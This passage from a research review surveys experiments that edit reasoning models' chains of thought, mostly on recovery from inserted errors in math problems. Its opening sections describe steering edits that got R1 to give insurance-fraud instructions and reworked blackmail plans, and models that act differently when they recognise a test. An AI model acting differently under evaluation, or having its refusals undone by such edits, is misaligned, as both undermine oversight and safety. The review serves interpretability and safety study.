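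Random insertion generally worked best. Targeted substitution did better only on reward hacking, possibly because words such as "cheat" are good warning signs of the behavior. Resampling was ineffective in all five situations, and more rounds didn't help. On harmful requests, all three methods stayed near 0% at first because R1 refused almost immediately, which left little reasoning to edit. They began to have an effect once the team also added steering text to the prompt. Across the experiments, editing the trace worked better than a prompt the team had optimised over several rounds.

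### Why the two sets of results differ

Both teams use the word "resampling", but for different operations. Macar and colleagues add doubt or an objection to the trace by keeping only candidates that express one, while the steering team only removes a phrase. If a model planning blackmail can't write "leverage", it can describe the same threat in other words, and the steering team found that resampling did produce different phrasings of the same behavior. Plans often return even after several rounds of deletion by meaning rather than by exact wording.

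Experiments on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, support the same conclusion. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a model whose developers had trained it to believe that evaluators prefer Python code with type hints, which are labels stating what kind of data a variable holds. The model used type hints in about 70% of cases when told it was in a test and in 12% when told it was in ordinary use. UK AISI resampled responses that mentioned the test, up to 20 times, until the mention was gone. About half of the new responses still had type hints. When told not to reason, the model used them only about 25% of the time, so the remaining reasoning probably still helped it act on the fact that it was being tested, perhaps through remarks about professional coding standards.

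Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, removed every mention of the test that they could detect. Use of type hints still differed between tests and ordinary use by 7 percentage points in a Nemotron model and 65 points in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. In both experiments, the prompt still contained the cues about testing, so the model could respond to them without writing about them.

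In their handwritten edits, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that raise a question and left the model to answer it, while much of the steering team's text supplies the answer, as in "So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation". The steering team could also insert its text repeatedly, which matters because models often return to their original course. For example, when R1 was asked for advice on insurance fraud, it reconsidered after the first substitution and still refused, but gave detailed instructions after the second.

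The choice of traces may also have mattered. Macar and colleagues edited traces that had led to blackmail once. The steering team edited new traces as the model wrote them, and in some of these the model may not have settled on a plan. No one has yet put the same sentences into the same traces and varied only how often they appear.

Text inserted at the start of a trace can also change a model's decisions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes between thoughts that a user is testing the model's abilities and thoughts that the user is testing its limits. Qwen3-32B complies with requests more often when it has the first kind of thought. The paper reports that 10 of 11 prefilled texts shifted compliance in the predicted direction. If each text were equally likely to shift compliance either way, and the results were independent, at least 10 would shift it in the predicted direction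 only about 0.6% of the time.

Editing the trace can change a model's aim, even when the inserted text is something the model would not have written. A new direction, repeated if necessary, seems to work better than expressing general doubt or removing a telltale phrase. This makes sense if the aim comes partly from the prompt, because the model can derive the same aim again from the unchanged prompt. The resampled sentences show that a specific objection that fits the plan can also work.

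Even a fully redirected trace doesn't always determine the answer. The steering team examined 30 cases in which targeted substitution failed to make R1 comply with a harmful request. In 83%, the program had missed a refusal because the model phrased it differently. In the other 17%, the trace appeared to change course but the answer didn't change accordingly. In several of these, R1 worked out the harmful content in its reasoning but began its answer with "I cannot fulfill this request."

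## Inserting one false or irrelevant step into a correct trace

Von Recum and colleagues inserted plainly false steps into the reasoning of nine open-weight models on mathematics problems and counted how often the models still reached the known answer. All but the smallest model recovered in more than 90% of continuations. Text unrelated to the problem disrupted some models much more. But the test used only problems that every model had already solved, and models recover far less often from their own mistakes on harder problems.

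### Seven edits at five positions

For the mathematics problems, Von Recum and colleagues took olympiad questions with a numerical answer that R1 had solved, had each of the nine models attempt them, and selected 600 that all nine got right. They allowed at most 20 problems with the same answer, because a model could otherwise score well by guessing common numbers. They selected 231 university-level and entrance-exam science problems in the same way, along with 326 logic problems, such as keeping track of seven objects as people swap them.

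They split each trace into steps at the blank lines and measured the position of step i by the amount of text up to that point:

tᵢ = (|R₁| + … + |Rᵢ|) / (|R₁| + … + |Rₙ|)

Here |Rⱼ| is the number of characters in step j, and n is the number of steps. They cut each trace at the steps closest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and made seven different edits at each cut.

| Edit | Category | What changes |
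|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Benign | Another model adds a correct next step |
| Paraphrase | Benign | Another model rewords the whole trace up to the cut |
| Random characters | Neutral | Random characters make up a third of the last step |
| Wikipedia text | Neutral | An unrelated paragraph replaces the last step |
| Wrong step | Adversarial | Another model adds a plausible but wrong next step |
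| False fact | Adversarial | Another model adds an invented mathematical statement |
| Unrelated opening | Adversarial | The start of a chain of thought on another topic replaces the last step |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, wrote all the new text except the random characters and the Wikipedia paragraphs. For the wrong steps and false facts, the prompt described it as "an evil mathematician". The model that wrote the original trace then continued each edited version eight times. With 35 edited versions of every trace, this came to about 2.9 million continuations.

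Five of the nine models are distilled versions of R1 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The others are Llama-Nemotron-8B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B. (The paper's text lists Phi-4-reasoning in place of the 32B distilled model, but the result tables contain the distilled model.)

The main measure is majority robustness, the share of edited traces from which at least five of the eight continuations reach the correct answer. It is a lenient measure. If every continuation had the same chance p of success, a trace would pass with probability

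P(at least 5 of 8) = Σₖ₌₅⁸ C(8, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k continuations out of eight. For p = 0.8 this is 94%, and for p = 0.9 it is over 99%. An edit that made one continuation in ten fail would therefore hardly show. The appendix of the paper has more sensitive figures for each model, edit and position. Their standard deviations only make sense if each continuation counts separately, so these figures are shares of correct continuations.

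### A false rule in the two-digit puzzle

The puzzle about the two-digit number shows what a false fact looks like. The number N satisfies 500 + N = 9N − 12, which gives N = 64. About 30% of the way through a trace from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the researchers inserted the claim that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. As an equation, this is

9N = (500 + N) − 10

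The model responded with "Wait, no, that's not quite right", restated the condition from the question and went on to write the correct equation.

This is an explicit correction, but the error was easy to catch. The false rule contradicts a sentence in the question, and following it gives N = 61.25, which isn't a two-digit number.

The published example of a wrong step for the same puzzle is also flawed, because the step is correct. It says that putting a 5 in front gives 500 plus the original number, and that this is 12 less than nine times the original, exactly as the question states. Von Recum and colleagues describe checks that the paraphrases kept their meaning, but no check that the wrong steps were wrong. If Qwen2.5 often failed to produce an error, the recovery rates for wrong steps are too high. But the rates for false facts are about the same, so such failures are unlikely to fully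 explain the recovery rates.

The model also returned to the puzzle after irrelevant text. It immediately wrote that a paragraph about slavery had nothing to do with a two-digit number. After an opening about bias in machine learning, it continued with an example about facial recognition before writing that it had gone off track.

### How often the models recovered

The next table gives the percentage of correct continuations on the mathematics problems after an edit at the 10% mark. It leaves out paraphrasing, which lowered scores in several models, apparently by removing expressions of doubt.

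| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | False fact | Random characters | Wikipedia text | Unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 89.0 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.5 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 87.7 | 97.1 | 84.0 |
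| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 91.8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 91.9 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 93.2 | 48.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 84.7 | 96.6 |

Von Recum and colleagues report no continuations from unedited traces, so inserting a correct step is the best available baseline. False content did very little harm compared with that baseline. A wrong step lowered the 1.5B model's score by 3.5 percentage points and every other model's by less than 2.

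The small model was wrong in 18.4% of continuations after a wrong step and in 14.9% after a correct one, so most of its failures have little to do with the errors. The test could include a problem if the model had solved it once, and a model that solves a problem only 70% of the time will often fail when it has to write most of the solution again.

The same reasoning explains much of why scores are lower after early edits. As the edit moves from the 10% mark to the 90% mark, the 1.5B model's score rises from 81.6% to 93.3% after a wrong step and from 85.1% to 96.2% after a correct one, so the gap stays at about 3 points. After an early cut, the model has more of the solution left to write and so more chances to make a mistake.

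Irrelevant text had larger effects, which varied a lot between models. After an unrelated opening at the 10% mark, EXAONE-Deep-32B solved fewer than half the problems it had solved before, although it recovered from almost every false step. It did better when the edit came later, reaching 80.4% at the 90% mark. With Wikipedia text, QwQ-32B did worse after later edits, falling from 84.7% after an early edit to 76.5% after a late one.

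An unrelated opening can do more harm than a false step, possibly because the model can check a false equation against the question but has nothing to check the opening against. Many of these models begin a new task with "Okay, so I need to…", so EXAONE may have continued with the new task.

Science and logic gave broadly similar results. On science problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was right in 90.9% of continuations after an early edit, whether the added step was correct or wrong. The 1.5B model did worse on logic, scoring 64.6% after a correct step and 56.9% after a wrong one.

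The researchers also used the logic problems to test repeated errors. They inserted up to five wrong steps, starting 30% of the way through the trace, and let the model write one paragraph between insertions. Accuracy fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five for both EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B. It fell from 98.4% to 93.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from 94.2% to 84.9% for the 7B version, and from 63.4% to 45.6% for the 1.5B version. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, it rose from 95.9% to 98.2%.

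Recovering from an error seems easier than locating one. In a separate test, the models had to identify the first mistake in a finished chain of thought. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B found it in only 30.1% of logical deduction cases and 25.9% of word sorting cases. A model continuing a trace has an easier task because the inserted error is the last thing in the text, and the model can redo the step without working out exactly what was wrong.

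### The cost in length

Even when the answer is right, recovery can take a lot of extra text. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each trace after an edit, not counting the inserted text, with the length of the original. The last column below is the median across all nine models.

| Edit | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | +14% | +1% | +8% | +6% |
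| Wrong step | +32% | +10% | +16% | +16% |
| False fact | +66% | +15% | +18% | +20% |
| Random characters | +111% | +6% | +6% | +18% |
| Unrelated opening | +146% | +22% | +35% | +35% |
| Wikipedia text | +665% | +54% | +167% | +158% |

For a typical model, a wrong step lengthens the trace by about 10 percentage points more than a correct one. Wikipedia paragraphs lengthen it by far the most, and the paper's abstract accordingly mentions increases of more than 200%. The average increase for Wikipedia text is 229% across all nine models, but 110% without R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Phi's traces grew by 331% after paraphrasing and by between 390% and 625% after every other kind of edit. These edits include correct steps, so errors can't be the reason for the growth.

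The averages also don't show whether every trace gets somewhat longer or a few get extremely long. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that a few get extremely long in a related setting, where a model uses tools and the experimenters disturb its inputs. Successful runs of Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average, while the median token count hardly changed.

### Errors in short solutions

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, and five models that had not learned to write long chains of thought. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, Llama 3.1 405B introduced an error, and the original model continued from there. Some errors moved a decimal point or swapped × for ÷, and others changed a phrase, for example from "60% of $5" to "60% more than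 $5".

Unlike von Recum and colleagues, they didn't restrict the test to problems the models had solved, and they also measured accuracy without an edit. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

| Model | Reasoning model | GSM8K, unedited | GSM8K, with error | MATH-500, unedited | MATH-500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
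| Command R7B | No | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | No | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Yes | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| R1 | Yes | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

R1 lost 7 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500, while the three smallest models lost more than 75 points on GSM8K. R1 fell further on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K built from templates, from 98.4% to 80.0%. QwQ-32B-Preview did much better than the large non-reasoning models on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 it lost about as many points as Llama 3.3 70B.

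QwQ's recovery also depended on which model wrote the opening. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 24.0% when it continued from another model's opening, compared with 66.4% when it continued from its own. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often didn't start its usual self-checking when the opening was in an unfamiliar style. R1 still reached 87.0% accuracy when it continued from the other model's openings.

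Silver and colleagues ran the models through outside providers and tested whether prefilling worked, but they couldn't guarantee it for every model. If R1's provider ignored the altered opening, R1 would have solved the problem from scratch, and the experiment would have counted this as recovery. Even if prefilling worked, 100 tokens are a small part of a trace that may run to thousands.

Silver and colleagues conclude that models without special training can correct themselves more often than earlier research suggested. They quote several explicit corrections, including one where a non-reasoning model changes a discount from 50% to the 30% given in the question. But Llama 3.3 70B failed on more than half of the GSM8K problems after an error. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about such models. Across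 four non-reasoning model families, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was.

### Five kinds of error and thirteen models

The type of error matters most for small models. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first few steps of a GSM8K solution, with or without an alteration, and had them finish it. They used 100 problems for each of five alterations:

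- a calculation with a wrong result, such as 9 × 4 = 15
- a correct intermediate result in a different unit, such as seconds instead of minutes
- a false equation attributed to the author of the problem, with the correct one left in place
- missing steps
- unnecessary extra remarks

Robustness here means the accuracy with the alteration divided by the accuracy without it. The slope in the last column is the average increase in robustness for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The other columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

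| Alteration | All 13 models | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 235B | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | −18.0 | −58 | −35 | −3 | 0.194 |
| Different unit | −8.6 | −33 | −7 | −7 | 0.065 |
| False claim by the author | −2.8 | −7 | −17 | −1 | 0.026 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | −3 | 0 | 0.031 |
| Extra remarks | −0.4 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

Inserting wrong calculations did the most harm on average, and larger models had the biggest advantage on this kind of error. Accuracy fell from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B, from 98% to 69% for Ministral 8B and from 98% to 73% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. The slopes for model size are rough estimates because Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which their developers don't publish. Differences of a few points between large models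 mean little with only 100 problems.

In one example, Mark has 42 + 14 buttons, and the altered solution gives the sum as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini follows the error, halving 54 and answering 27. In another, Gemini 3 Flash corrects an inserted $89 to $33 and gets the right total.

The unit results are harder to interpret because the intermediate result is still correct. When a question asked for minutes, GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 seconds, which is the right length of time in the wrong unit. Other questions ask only how long something takes, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

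These results don't apply directly to reasoning models. Several of the 13 models can write a long chain of thought before answering, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal don't say whether they turned this on. The altered steps also come from a reference solution rather than the model's own trace. Gemini called the error it was given a typo in "the partial solution", as if checking someone else's work. This may partly explain why the large models did so much better here than Llama 3.3 70B did in the experiment by Silver and colleagues.

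### Problems the models have already solved

Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that their model solved only some of the time. Von Recum and colleagues instead used 600 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could solve, which makes them easy for one with 32 billion. Their benchmark therefore tests how reliably a model recovers from an inserted step when it knows well how to solve the problem, but not whether it would notice an error on a problem at the limit of its ability.

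Difficulty has a large effect even among problems a model has solved. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, which is not a reasoning model, and had the model continue. It gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Some of these answers would probably have been wrong without the edit, since the model's overall accuracy on the hard tasks was only 57.9%. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, errors led to wrong answers less often, and the difference between easy and hard tasks was smaller.

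Models do much worse when the error is their own than when it was inserted. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed traces by Qwen3-4B on the 2026 AIME, cut each trace at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the examples shown, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but after a certain point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) measured how often a model moves from a wrong intermediate answer to the right one within the next 256 tokens. When most of its recent answers differed from the current one, a Qwen3 model recovered in 31.3% of continuations and a DeepSeek model in 27.9%. When all its recent answers were the same, the rates were 10.3% and 5.4%. Longer continuations would probably give higher rates.

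The closest test on open-weight models from 2026 corrects an error instead of inserting one. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) located errors that the models tended to repeat, corrected a single one, and let the model continue. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 17% to 41% and that of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 5% to 27%. The samples are small (41 and 22 cases), and the correction had little effect on the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam. But the low success rates without a correction show that these newer models seldom recovered from such errors by themselves.

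Models may recover less easily from their own errors than from inserted ones for two reasons. A model's own errors occur on problems that are hard for it, where it may not have a correct approach to return to. They are also plausible to the model, unlike an inserted rule that contradicts the question. Researchers could separate these explanations by inserting wrong steps from a model's failed attempts at a problem into its successful attempts at the same problem. If the model recovered from these as easily as from the errors that Qwen2.5 generated, the difficulty of the problems would be the more likely explanation.

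## Starting the trace with unhelpful reasoning

Models that recover from nearly every false step in the middle of a correct solution often fail when the trace starts with unhelpful text. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) began traces with text that rambled, solved another question or reached a wrong answer. In the worst case accuracy fell by 92%, even though the larger models almost always recognised off-topic text when asked about it. These openings were much longer than the false steps in other experiments and had no correct reasoning before them, and later studies suggest that both differences matter.

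### Four kinds of opening

Yang and colleagues prefilled each trace with one of four kinds of text. One of their questions is to find p(8), where p is a polynomial of degree 5 with p(n) = n/(n² − 1) for n = 2, 3, …, 7. The answer is 3/56.

| Kind | What the text does | Who wrote it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambles without mentioning the problem | The researchers (15 texts) | "Let me check that. I know the answer to this." |
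| Irrelevant | Solves a different question | R1-Distill models (1,590 texts) | Works out that photosynthesis produces sugar |
| Misdirecting | Solves a slightly altered question | R1-Distill models, after o4-mini altered the question | Finds p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3, which is 1/15 |
| Incorrect | Attempts the right question and fails | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Concludes that p(8) = 1/9 |

The misdirecting text correctly derives an answer of 1/15, but for an altered question, so the model can only detect the mismatch by comparing the text with the question it was given.

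To get incorrect texts, the researchers had the 1.5B model attempt each question five times at a high temperature and kept one of the wrong attempts. The model got some questions right all five times, so this part of the experiment covers only 1,240 of the 2,064 questions, and those questions are probably harder than average. The full set combines the 2024 AIME, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

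The researchers also made shorter versions of the irrelevant and misdirecting texts by keeping only the first 10%, 33% or 66%.

### Recognising unhelpful text

Yang and colleagues tested five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the recognition test, the prompt contained both the question and the text, and the model had to give a yes-or-no verdict. For irrelevant and misdirecting texts, it had to classify the text as solving either the given question or a different one.

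The models were best at recognising uninformative text, followed by irrelevant, misdirecting and incorrect text. Accuracy rose with model size, and large models recognised irrelevant text almost perfectly. All the models had great difficulty recognising incorrect text. They were worse at judging a failed solution than at solving the same question from scratch, and they accepted correct solutions much more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. They may therefore tend to approve any text that addresses the right question.

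The 7B model's scores partly reflect trouble following the instructions. In 89% of its errors on full-length irrelevant texts, it tried to answer the question instead of judging the text.

The correct verdict on every unhelpful text was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. The models probably didn't do this, because they scored lower on misdirecting texts than on irrelevant ones even though the instruction was the same. The wording also made the task easier by naming the fault to look for, a hint that a model doesn't get when it is solving a problem.

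### Recovering from the same text

Without inserted text, all five models solved more than 70% of the questions on average. Every kind of opening lowered their accuracy, and the irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting texts lowered it the most. The 92% drop is relative to the original accuracy, so a model that normally solves 80% of the questions would solve about 6%.

The published examples of misdirecting and incorrect texts end with a boxed final answer. A model that continues from there has what looks like a finished solution and only has to close the thinking tag and repeat the answer. To recover, it would have to reopen a question that appears settled, which is harder than correcting a false step when most of the solution is still to be written.

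The shortest irrelevant texts don't have this problem, since they contain only the first tenth of a trace. The most surprising result with these texts was that the 7B model was about 1.3 times as accurate as the 70B model. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, where larger models did no better than smaller ones or even did worse. The pattern was weaker when they kept 33% or 66% of the text, and with the full text all sizes did about equally badly.

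Warning the models in the prompt that their earlier thoughts might contain mistakes didn't help; accuracy changed by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the unhelpful opening helped more, but accuracy stayed well below normal. The smallest model in each family was also the least distracted when the inserted text concerned a harmful request.

### Thirty successes and thirty failures

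Yang and colleagues read 30 successful and 30 failed continuations by the 70B model after short irrelevant openings.

| Outcome | What happened | Continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question | 16 |
| Success | It returned to the right question only in its answer, after the trace | 9 |
| Success | It got the right answer by chance | 5 |
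| Failure | It continued in line with the irrelevant text | 28 |
| Failure | It returned to the right question but made a mistake | 2 |

In 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped at least once to re-examine its reasoning, but it only checked steps within the wrong problem, not whether it was solving the right one. A model working on photosynthesis can repeatedly confirm that plants make sugar without getting closer to p(8). Expressions of doubt in a trace are weak evidence that a model will recover, since nearly all the failures contained them too.

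In the nine cases where the model recovered only in its answer, the trace was about another question. The work that led to the right answer came after the closing tag, so someone reading only the trace would miss it. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of successes and failures, the sample doesn't show how common each outcome is among all continuations.

### Text to judge and text to continue

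Good recognition may not lead to recovery because the text appears in a different place in each test. In the recognition test, it is in the user's message for the model to evaluate, while in the recovery test it is the beginning of the model's own output, and a model basically works by continuing the text it is given.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* tested how much this placement matters. The experimenters cut failed traces by Qwen3-4B short and added a brief text such as "Solve with a different way." Inside the trace, neither these instructions nor unrelated words such as "turtle" worked better than adding nothing. When the experimenters ended the model's turn and sent the same text as a new user message, the model reached the right answer much more often.

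This suggests that an instruction affects models more when it comes from the user than when the same words appear in their own reasoning. But a new message also starts a new reply, which may explain some of the improvement.

### How the two designs differ

Von Recum and colleagues found that their models recovered from almost every inserted step. They object that Yang and colleagues' design is less realistic and closer to a prompt attack, because it includes none of the model's own reasoning on the problem. The two experiments also differ in other ways.

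| | Yang and colleagues | von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Start of the trace | 10% to 90% of the way through |
| Length of off-topic reasoning | 10% to 100% of a trace | One sentence |
| Source of off-topic reasoning | R1-Distill models | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Correct reasoning before the edit | None | The model's own trace up to the edit |
| Problems | All questions in five datasets | Only problems that every model had solved |

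Even with the more favourable design, recovery from off-topic reasoning was far from complete. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" directly after each edit. When the edit was an unrelated opening at the 10% mark, this raised majority robustness by 20.5 percentage points on average, so robustness must have been below 80% without the added word. For the other six edits, the gain at that position was never more than 3.3 points.

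Both studies find that models have trouble when a trace begins to address a different question. Their results differ more when the trace addresses the right question but contains errors. To test this, von Recum and colleagues inserted a single false step, while Yang and colleagues inserted an entire failed solution.

The choice of problems can't explain the large losses by itself. Yang and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with its own baseline on the same questions, so questions that a model can never solve lower both figures. The choice of problems could still make the losses larger if unhelpful reasoning hurts models more on problems that they only sometimes solve.

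### A model's own failed openings

Several studies have tested whether models have trouble only with text from elsewhere, or also when they continue from the beginnings of their own failed traces.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) used problems from the 2024 AIME that a model solved in some attempts but not in others. For each model, the experimenters took ten failed traces, each on a different problem, kept the first 15% of each trace, and had the model write 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the models started from scratch. This held for QwQ-32B as well as for the distilled models.

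*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared how R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B performed when it continued from the opening of a failed trace and from the opening of a correct one. The test used 131 MATH-500 problems that the model had both solved and failed in earlier attempts. Its accuracy was 50.3% from scratch, 38.3% after the first 30% of a failed trace and 70.3% after the first 30% of a correct one. Accuracy fell as the failed opening got longer.

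So an opening can do harm even when it contains no foreign text. But the model in this experiment still solved about three quarters as many problems as it did from scratch. *Re²* (2026) reports that for most failed responses, keeping just the first 20% caused a significant drop in accuracy, and concludes that models rarely recover from misguided early reasoning. The results of Kim and colleagues don't support a conclusion that strong, at least for openings of this length.

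These openings may also follow an approach that is valid but hard to carry out. The model then has no error to correct, and its best response is to try a different approach.

### Longer distractions and harder problems

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, combined features of both designs. They cut a model's correct trace between 0% and 80% of the way through, then added the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question. The distraction was therefore in the model's own style but much longer than one sentence.

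They tested 15 open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems. The first set was the same for every model, and each model had solved its problems in all eight attempts. The second set was different for each model and contained problems that model had solved. Five of the models also appear in the benchmark by von Recum and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct continuations.

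| Model | One unrelated sentence at the 10% mark (von Recum and colleagues) | A fifth of another trace, shared problems (Li and Goyal) | A fifth of another trace, the model's own set (Li and Goyal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.5 | 60.6 | 38.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.9 | 73.5 | 45.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.5 | 81.4 | 49.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.1 | 69.8 | 45.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 96.6 | 79.7 | 62.6 |

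All five models did worse with the longer distraction, by 9 to 24 points on the shared problems. Length is the most plausible explanation, because a longer distraction gives the model more of another solution to continue from and puts the original problem further back in the trace. The drop is unlikely to come from the problems' difficulty or from text the model didn't write, since every model solved these problems reliably and had written its own distraction.

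The last two columns show how problem selection affects recovery from the same kind of edit. Averaged over all 15 models, recovery was 74.9% on the shared problems and about 54% on the models' own sets. Part of this gap is probably due to models failing some problems on a second attempt even without the edit.

Li and Goyal also found that stronger models aren't necessarily better at recovering. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the mathematics benchmarks (82.6%) but recovered in only 33.4% of cases on the shared problems. In the Qwen3 family, the 1.7B model recovered in 98.4% of cases, the 8B model in 85.9% and the 32B model in 71.8%. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern after short irrelevant openings. Size may not be the cause, though, because the developers trained Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning and the two smaller models by distillation. Among the distilled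 versions of R1, the smallest model was the worst at recovering.

### Finished solutions and first attempts

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a wrong result by keeping almost everything else the same. They took the final write-up from a correct attempt at an AIME problem, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. In a second version, they changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. Both versions ended with "Alternatively", which invited the model to try another approach.

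R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer in 94.8% of cases with the unaltered text and in 28.5% with the wrong number. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. The two versions had the same position and source and nearly the same wording, so the difference must come from the number. But the unaltered text practically gives the model the answer, so the difference includes that help as well as the harm from the wrong number.

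The 7B model wrote only about 18% more text after the wrong number than after the right one (1,120 tokens compared with 946), so in most cases it apparently didn't work through the whole problem again. This fits the large losses Yang and colleagues found with complete solutions, where the model also starts with a result it only needs to accept.

An unfinished attempt does less harm. Liao and colleagues built a benchmark called LaBoR from 53 competition problems, each paired with a flawed first attempt by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The attempts average 1,355 tokens and stop where the model was about to write "Alternatively". To make the test hard, the researchers kept only attempts from which both the 7B and the 14B distilled models had failed to recover.

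Most of the eight models tested on the 53 problems lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points compared with starting from scratch, and Qwen3-235B lost nothing. A loss of 3.7 points is about two problems, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. The losses are modest for openings of more than a thousand tokens, so length alone doesn't determine how much harm an opening does. These openings are attempts at the right question that stop before the model has settled on an answer, so it can still try a new approach next.

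### Why early edits do more harm

An early edit leaves the model with more of the solution to write and fewer correct steps to return to, so the effect of the edit's position is hard to isolate.

The benefit of adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening fell from 20.5 points at the 10% mark to 10.9 at 30%, 8.0 at 50% and under 7 at the last two positions. At later positions, the trace already contained more of the model's own reasoning, so the reminder made less difference.

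Jia and Mu found a similar trend for altered steps in shorter solutions. Errors led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases when they came early, 27.4% in the middle and 22.5% late. But among edits with three or four steps left to write, the rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, so late errors were no longer the least harmful. Many of the late edits in this comparison came from short solutions to hard reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu think the difficulty of the task matters more than the position of the error, although they didn't have enough data to control for position, remaining steps and difficulty together.

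## Adding and removing expressions of doubt

After an edit, reasoning models often write "Wait" and then return to the right answer. The doubt may cause the recovery, or both may happen when a model can detect an error. Experiments that add or remove doubt suggest that the word itself is mostly unnecessary. But reconsidering does help in some places, mainly where the model hasn't settled on an answer and is capable of finding a correct approach.

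### How much doubt follows an edit

Von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit indicates that the earlier reasoning contains errors or irrelevant information. The share of sentences expressing such doubt was 0.153 in unedited traces. It rose sharply right after an edit, more so for false or irrelevant text than for benign changes, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

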